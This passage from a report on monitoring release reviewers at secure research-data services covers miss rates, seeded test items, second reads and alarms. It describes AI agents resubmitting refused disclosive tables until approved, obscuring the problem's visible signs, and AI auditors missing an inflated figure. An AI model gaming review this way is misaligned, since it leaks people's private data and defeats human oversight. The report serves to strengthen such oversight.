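A miss rate calculated per submission would not reveal this. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 10% of disclosive submissions, and an agent submits each of ten disclosive tables until reviewers approve it or have refused it ten times. On average, the log will contain about 65 submissions and between 6 and 7 wrong approvals. The miss rate per submission is still 10%, as it would be if the agent had submitted each table once, but about two-thirds of the tables have left the environment.

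*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents that work through long tasks, separating the hazard at each opportunity for an error from the failure of the whole task. In release review, the equivalent of the task is the underlying result, meaning one finding about one group of people, regardless of its layout or how often someone submits it. The miss rate per result is the number of results released at least once in disclosive form, divided by the number submitted at least once in that form.

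The service should count false refusals per result too. If a reviewer refuses a safe table twice and then approves it unchanged, the log contains two refusals and one approval, but only one result was delayed. The service should record the number of review rounds separately as a measure of delay.

To count this way, the service has to know which submissions are versions of the same result. It can number each result when it is first submitted and require later versions to carry that number. According to OpenSAFELY, a common error in requests is failing to explain how an output differs from a version that reviewers have already seen. An agent might also submit a revised table as a new one, so software should look for outputs with the same variables and nearly the same people. This search would also help with differencing. HBS (2026), Northern Ireland's service for health data, already tells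 researchers to make sure that nobody can calculate small counts from tables it has previously cleared.

### Why ten attempts may not be independent

The figure of 65% assumes that each review is independent of the others, which may be far from true. At one extreme, reviewers might always overlook the problem in one disclosive table out of ten and always recognise it in the other nine. Their miss rate on first submissions would be 10%, and the share released would still be 10% after ten attempts.

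Retries can also be more dangerous than the formula implies. The agent learns from each refusal what the reviewer objected to, and it may remove the visible sign of the problem without removing the problem. If the chance of approval rose by 5 percentage points with each attempt, from 10% on the first to 30% on the fifth, the agent would have a 68% chance of getting the table out within five attempts. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent that rewrites a table until someone approves it will tend to end up with whichever version the reviewer finds least alarming.

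The way a service assigns reviewers also affects how often an agent can get a problem past review by resubmitting. Suppose four of the service's five reviewers would never miss a certain problem and the fifth would miss it half the time. A randomly chosen reviewer has a 10% chance of missing it. If every resubmission goes to a random reviewer, an agent that submits ten times has a 65% chance of success. If every resubmission goes back to the first reviewer, the chance is about 20%, because the agent can succeed only if that reviewer is the lenient one. Resubmissions should therefore normally return to the original reviewer, although an appeal should go to someone else.

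Evidence on repeated reviews comes from AI reviewers and is mixed. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), only 3 of 6 AI auditors noticed that a research report had inflated a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. In another case, 5 of 9 auditors caught a wrong error rate. Repeating those audits would have found more mistakes, but anyone who kept resubmitting the report would also soon have found an auditor who approved it.

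Other AI reviewers hardly vary. When Chen and colleagues ran each judgement three times with identical instructions, two of their models changed their decision in only about 1% of cases, while another changed its decision in 16.8%. Resubmitting an unchanged file to either of the first two would achieve little, but resubmitting it to the third would fairly often produce a different decision. These figures cover all decisions, including correct ones, so they aren't miss rates. A service can cheaply run the same test on its own AI pre-reviewer before allowing agents to resubmit.

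Some resubmissions will have fixed the problem and should be approved. Someone has to check that the released version was still disclosive before counting a later approval as a miss.

### What data services publish

No data service appears to publish a miss rate or a false refusal rate for its reviewers. The published figures mostly cover speed, volume and satisfaction.

OpenSAFELY has published the most detail. Between July 2021 and October 2022 it received 447 requests for review and answered 91% within its seven-day target. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most requests still take fewer than seven days and most checks under 30 minutes. OpenSAFELY's list of rejection reasons is the closest thing to a published error analysis, but it doesn't include the number of rejections or how many were justified. The service could calculate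 more, because its audit trail includes every change checkers request and every response from researchers (Bennett Institute, 2025).

The ONS reported in an undated newsletter that its average clearance time was close to 15 working days, when it had asked researchers to allow at least 10. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *PLIDA Board Annual Report 2025-26* has a section on key metrics for the bureau's DataLab, a secure research environment, next to a summary of incidents. The bureau's *DataLab and Data Integration User Experience Survey* reports that 69% of DataLab users who had submitted outputs rated communication about clearance as good or very good in 2025. A service could score well on that question even if it approved every output, as long as it communicated politely. The bureau's *Workflow status* explains that the DataLab also records when a request needs more information, so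 the bureau could calculate the share of requests that go back to the researcher.

Nobody seems to have shown that any of the ten rates changes when release reviewers start making more mistakes. Working services do collect review time, queue age and reasons for changes, but they use them to manage workloads. The rest are borrowed to some degree. Seeded items come from security screening and clinical laboratories, accuracy by position in the shift from studies of vigilance, and agreement with wrong AI advice largely from radiology. Government archives have recorded appeal reversals the longest. Output checkers suggested counting what one reviewer misses and another catches, but apparently nobody has published the results.

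Borrowed measures may still work. The miss rate on seeded items is the strongest candidate because it measures the failure directly, though only for the kinds of item the service seeds. Reviewers may also be more careful if they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers detect in ordinary work. They also report that no AI company has shared a comparable test of the people who review its agents, so release review can't simply adopt results from those companies.

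Two British projects could provide some of the missing evidence. DARE UK's *SOAR* compared a semi-automated checking tool with manual checks at the ONS, where two people independently review every output. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES*, a pilot of similar tools, was due to finish in October 2026. Comparisons like these can show where software and people disagree, but not how often both are wrong. Measuring that would require experts who have seen neither decision to judge a sample of the outputs, including some that both had approved.

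## Collecting the evidence and setting alarms

To calculate a miss rate, a service has to know which outputs its reviewers should have refused, which the log of their decisions doesn't show. It can find out by putting outputs with a known correct decision into the queue (seeded test items), having a second reviewer check real outputs without knowing the first decision (blind second reads), or re-examining outputs after they have left (audits). With seeded items, the service is sure of the correct decision, but the items are artificial. Second reads use real outputs, but the second reviewer can also be wrong. An audit can take later releases into account, but it happens too late to stop the file from leaving.

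### Building test items

A test item should look like an ordinary request, with a project, a description, code and counts. The service should build it from synthetic data, so that a mistake can't release anyone's information. The PIONEER files described earlier, which hid invented patient records in ordinary-looking results, are good models. Differencing is harder to imitate, because a reviewer can detect it only if the service has also planted an earlier table from the same invented project.

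The queue needs safe test items as well as disclosive ones, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Some of the safe items should look risky at first, such as a table with a zero that discloses nothing. Two experts should agree on the correct decision before an item is added. But if the service drops every item the experts disagree on, its miss rate will cover only the clearer cases.

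The miss rate depends on the stage at which counting starts, so the service needs some items that start with the automated checks and others that go straight to the human queue.

Reviewers will approve some disclosive test items, so the airlock needs a list of all test items and must refuse to release them even with a valid approval. Reviewers must not be able to see the list. The service should test the block with a harmless file before using any disclosive ones. It should also leave test items out of its workload figures, and out of its record of earlier releases so that it doesn't compare real tables with invented ones.

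### What airports have learned from projected threats

Airports have used seeded items for decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few projected threats, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results.

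*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Those with a detection rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

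However, screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the projected threats. Results on projected threats helped distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones but overstated how many real threats screeners would catch. Reviewers who miss 10% of seeded outputs could likewise have a higher miss rate on real outputs.

The screeners' scores rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the images even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%, because at that level the test no longer distinguishes well between screeners.

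A release service that follows this advice could set off its own alarm, because replacing easy items with hard ones raises the miss rate even if reviewers are as careful as before. The service could try out each new item for a few weeks before counting it toward the miss rate, and keep some older items for comparison.

Screeners also sometimes spot a projected threat because it looks fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to find, and this flaw affected almost one image in six. It had little effect on the overall results. Without it, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

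In release review, test items might be recognisable because they come from a project nobody has heard of or have unusually tidy paperwork. To check, a service could ask a former reviewer to pick out the test items from a batch that also contains real ones. If the former reviewer does much better than chance, current reviewers can probably recognise the test items too.

### Whether test items improve detection

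The airport study can't show whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats, because every screener in it worked with projection. The evidence on this comes from laboratory experiments, mostly with students. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T to a block of 250 helped the students find the letter in the ordinary displays without raising false alarms.

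In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, but when the added displays contained only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other. If a service seeds only tables with small cells, its reviewers may be no more likely to notice patient records in a notebook. Services that allow agents should seed the kinds of files agents submit, including long scripts and batches of nearly identical tables.

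*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared seeding with double reading for the same amount of work. In one arrangement, two people searched every image for simulated tumours. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used to search extra images that always contained a tumour. Seeding probably raised the share of tumours found, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. People had become more willing to report a tumour, while their ability to distinguish tumours from background stayed about the same.

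The extra images raised the share with a tumour to 44%, far higher than any service would choose, so a few seeded items a week should have a smaller effect. Still, the result is another reason to seed safe items. Without them, a service could think its reviewers had become more skilled when they were only refusing more often.

Reviewers don't need to learn immediately that an item was a test. Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback alone. Immediate feedback can do harm at airports, because a screener who learns that a bag contains no projected threat may assume it contains no threat at all. A service could instead discuss the results with reviewers once a week and retire the items it discusses.

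Small services will struggle to seed enough test items. OpenSAFELY's published figures work out at six or seven requests a week, so 20 disclosive test requests a week would outnumber the real ones. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, advises that short bursts of projected threats, spaced further apart, work as well as random ones. A burst might keep reviewers alert, but they would recognise it as a test more easily. Several services could also share a library of test items, which would save preparation time but not reviewing time.

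### Second reads of approvals and refusals

The second reader must not be able to guess the first decision. The service should mix refused and approved files, because a reader who receives them in separate batches will soon work out which is which. The reader should see the original file and only those earlier releases that existed at the first review, because the first reviewer could not have compared the file with later ones.

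Second reads reveal overcaution much more easily than missed disclosures. In the earlier invented example, a random sample of 20 refusals would contain about 15 mistakes. A random sample of 20 approvals would have about an 8% chance of containing a mistake, and a sample of 100 would have a 36% chance.

The second reader may also miss what the first one missed. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which two people searching the same images tended to miss the same targets, although Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed. Two approvals therefore don't prove that an output is safe. For a few of the sampled outputs, someone should rerun the code and count the people.

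### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search for relevant documents in a large lawsuit. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read the most promising ones and discard the rest unread. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the lawyers missed. *Review validation statistics*, documentation from Relativity, which makes such software, defines the elusion rate as the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

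In release review, the approved outputs are equivalent to the discarded pile, because nobody plans to look at them again. The elusion rate is the share of approved outputs that are disclosive. In the invented service it is 4 in 935, or 0.4%, even though the miss rate is 20%.

To convert one rate to the other, the service has to know how many disclosive outputs its reviewers correctly refused. If all 65 refusals were correct, the miss rate would be 4 in 69, or 6%, but it would be higher if any were wrong. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from a professional association for this kind of legal work, warns that testing only the discarded pile can overestimate how much a review has found. It recommends sampling the other piles too. For a research service, this means giving refusals a second read even if its only concern is false releases.

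A sample gives a range rather than a single figure. In a worked example in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, the elusion rate probably lies between 0.06% and 0.81%. In a discarded pile of 100,000 documents, that means 60 to 810 relevant documents were missed, and the lawyers would have found between 83% and 99% of all the relevant documents.

### The re-review of American nuclear records

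The largest audit of this kind was of declassified US government files. A law passed in 1998 required the Department of Energy to tell Congress about nuclear secrets that agencies had accidentally released in those files. Its reviewers went back through records already open to the public at the National Archives. The percentages in ISOO's audit of withdrawn records, described earlier, do not cover the nuclear secrets that the department's reviewers withdrew.

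According to *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006), the Department of Energy had by then reviewed 204 million pages, at a cost of nearly $22 million, and found 2,766 documents containing secrets. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, put the number of withdrawn pages at 6,640, or about one in 31,000, at a cost of about $3,300 per page.

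The total number of pages is uncertain. ISOO wrote in April 2006 that the re-review had covered "over 35 million pages to date". The department's reports support the higher figure, since one alone covered about 100 million pages. Perhaps the department examined some collections much more closely than others. If it found all 6,640 pages among 35 million, the error rate would be nearly six times as high.

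The individual reports show how much the rate varied. The most recent in the table is the Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007).

| Report to Congress | Source | Pages examined | Pages with secrets | Per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Department of Energy | About 100 million | 840 | 8 |
| Fourth | Department of Energy | About 28 million | 60 | 2 |
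| Twelfth | Department of Energy | About 1.28 million | 574 | 450 |
| Twenty-first | Department of Energy | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3 |
| Twenty-second | Aftergood | Over 465,000 | 736 | 1,600 |
| Twenty-fifth | Department of Energy | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 300 |

The highest rate is several hundred times the lowest, probably because the collections differed so much. A service that audits a random sample of all its releases could find a low overall error rate and miss one type of file with a very high rate. It should therefore report results by file type and record the cause of each error. In the twenty-fifth report, 307 of the 515 documents had incorrect or missing secrecy markings, which the department thought might have contributed to their release.

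The audit also reduced readers' access to records. To protect the 9 pages in the twenty-first report, the National Archives withdrew a glass slide and seven whole reels of microfilm, each equivalent to about 2,100 pages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) argued that the programme pursued "absolute risk avoidance" even though the error rate had become tiny. The department held that old weapon designs are the most useful to a country building its first bomb. A research service should decide before an audit which kinds of error would justify withdrawing a result, or it may withdraw a lot of material to protect a small amount of information.

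The Department of Energy also audited other agencies' decisions before the files were opened, and reported in an early letter to Congress that these checks had stopped about 2,250 documents from being released by mistake. A research service can do the same by choosing its second-read sample straight after the first decision and holding those files until the second reader has finished. Audits after release are still needed to catch differencing between an approved table and later ones.

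### How many items are enough

If reviewers catch all 60 disclosive test items, their true miss rate may still be nearly 5%. A team with a miss rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ of catching all 60. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so 4.9% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of items gives approximately the same limit. With 20 items and no misses, the limit is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items. If the team misses 3 of the 60, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

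Re-reading real approvals takes far more work than using test items because false releases are rare. If 1 release in 1,000 is false, a second reader who catches every false release needs about 3,000 re-reads for a 95% chance of finding at least one (0.999ⁿ falls to 5% at about *n* = 3,000). At 10 minutes each, that is 500 hours of work. A second reader who catches only 80% of the false releases they see needs about 3,700 re-reads. If a team misses 10% of disclosive items, 29 disclosive test items are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

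A service needs both test items and second reads, because test items can't show how many real disclosive outputs are arriving. It would be sensible to use test items for the weekly warning and let the results of second reads build up over a year.

### A weekly alarm

Suppose a service seeds 20 disclosive items a week and considers a miss rate of 10% normal. On average, reviewers will miss 2 of the 20, but in some weeks they will miss more by chance. The table shows how often an alarm would sound at three settings, assuming misses are independent.

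| Alarm sounds at | True miss rate 10% | True miss rate 20% | True miss rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more misses | 13% of weeks | 59% | 89% |
| 5 or more misses | 4% of weeks | 37% | 76% |
| 6 or more misses | 1% of weeks | 20% | 58% |

With the alarm at 5 misses, a team working normally will set it off about twice a year. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the alarm will sound within two weeks 94% of the time. An alarm at 4 would be quicker, but it would give about seven false alarms a year, and managers would probably start to ignore it. The choice should depend on how harmful the data holder thinks a false release would be.

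The service should set a similar alarm for safe items that reviewers refuse. Without it, a manager who responds to the first alarm by telling everyone to be careful will not see the false refusals that follow.

### Catching a slow drift

A weekly alarm starts afresh each Monday, so it can miss a team that gets slightly worse and stays that way. A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, adds up the excess from week to week:

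new total = previous total + this week's misses − 3

Each week, the service adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts 3, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. The 3 is halfway between the 2 misses expected at the normal miss rate and the 4 expected if the rate doubles. The total tends to fall in a normal week, but it tends to rise by about 1 a week if the miss rate has doubled. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 5.

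For example, suppose reviewers miss 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 items in six successive weeks. The weekly alarm never sounds, because no week has 5 misses. The running total goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the chart's alarm sounds in the sixth week.

With these settings, a team whose miss rate stays at 10% would set off a false alarm only about once in six years on average. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, the chart would take about five weeks to signal the change. To make false alarms about as rare with a weekly alarm, the service would have to raise the threshold to 7 misses, and the alarm would then take over eleven weeks to detect the same change. A weekly alarm set at 5 misses detects it in under three weeks but produces those two false alarms a year. A service can run both, using the weekly alarm for sudden failures and the chart for gradual ones.

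### Results for individual reviewers

Twenty items a week may be enough for a team of five, but each reviewer sees only about four of them and would need 15 weeks to see 60. In the airport study, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They consider that enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. At four items a week, a reviewer would take about nine months to a year and a half to see that many.

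Acting sooner risks punishing reviewers for bad luck. If five equally good reviewers each have a true miss rate of 10% and each see 20 items, there is about an even chance that at least one will miss 4 or more, a measured miss rate of at least 20%. A service can still show reviewers their own results early, and discuss particular mistakes with them, without ranking anyone.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

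The service should agree its responses in advance, because the middle of an alarm is a bad time to negotiate them.

| Alarm | Check first | If the change is real |
|---|---|---|
| More disclosive test items approved | Were this week's items harder or wrongly labelled? | Reduce load, add second reads before release, re-examine recent approvals |
| More wrong all-clears from the AI followed | Has the AI model or its display changed? | Hide its finding until the reviewer has decided, re-examine approvals that followed it |
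| More safe test items refused | Has a rule become stricter? | Re-examine recent refusals, release the safe outputs, clarify or change the rule |
| Reviews suddenly faster | Is there new software, or are the files simpler? | Seed more test items before drawing a conclusion |
| Queue getting older | Is someone away, or has an agent submitted a large batch? | Cap submissions or add reviewers |
| A false release confirmed | What else could someone combine it with? | Tell the data holder, pause similar outputs, look for others with the same cause |

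Checking the measurement should take a day or two at most. Suppose reviewers miss 6 of the 20 items in one week. Once the manager has looked at the 6 and confirmed that the expected decisions were correct, the service can immediately seed another 20 items of similar difficulty. If the true miss rate is still 10%, there is a 4% chance of 5 or more misses in the second set. In the meantime, the service can add second reads for the riskiest files, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

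The missed items often suggest the cause. If 5 of the 6 were web reports with hidden data, reviewers probably need training on that format, and a specialist should check those files until the reviewers are trained. If the misses include simple tables and mostly came at the end of long days, reducing reviewers' workload is more likely to help. If reviewers applied the rule correctly and still approved disclosive tables, perhaps because the rule counts admissions instead of patients, the service has to change the rule.

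Next, the service should re-examine real decisions made since the problem began. A rough starting date is the last time the cumulative-sum chart's total was zero, which was six weeks before the alarm in the example above. If the service approves 100 outputs a week, it has 600 to re-read, or about 100 hours of work at 10 minutes each. It should start with the types of file that reviewers missed in the tests.

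Pausing release is the most disruptive response, as UK Biobank's researchers found, so the service should pause as little as it can. If the problem is with saved models, the service can keep releasing tables. If it affects only requests made by agents, people can keep submitting their own. A complete stop makes sense when the service cannot tell which outputs are affected, or when the airlock has failed. Someone on duty should have the authority to pause release without waiting for a committee.

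The service also needs a test for restarting. Requiring a perfect score on 60 disclosive items would be too strict, because even a team with a 5% miss rate would fail about 95% of the time. If the service allows up to 9 misses, a team with the normal 10% miss rate will pass 93% of the time, and a team still missing 30% will pass less than 1% of the time.

### Gaming and the effect on staff

People whose jobs depend on a rate have a reason to improve it without improving their work. Reviewers judged on missed test items can refuse anything doubtful, or warn colleagues about tests they have seen. A manager who reports the miss rate to the data holder can be just as tempted to choose easy items, or to remove a difficult one as "unfair" after reviewers have missed it.

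The service can make this harder by having someone outside the review team choose the items and by reporting missed disclosures and false refusals together. It should record every item it removes and why. Occasional covert tests would also help, as they do at airports. A cooperative researcher could submit a disclosive table, made from synthetic data, through their own project, though the airlock would still have to block the file. Reviewers would be unlikely to recognise the test, and it would show whether the automated checks, the AI pre-review and the human decision work together.

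Nobody seems to have studied how this kind of monitoring affects output checkers. Regular feedback might make a monotonous job more satisfying, which is one reason Riz à Porta and colleagues give for using projected threats. But reviewers who think management is trying to catch their mistakes may become slower and more defensive, and refuse more safe outputs.

The service should therefore tell reviewers that the queue contains test items, roughly how many there are, and what it will do with the results. Knowing this shouldn't spoil the measurement, since the airport screeners also knew about the projected threats. The service should use the results to adjust workloads and training before it considers action against any individual. It should also let reviewers challenge the expected decision on a test item, because the reviewers will sometimes be right.
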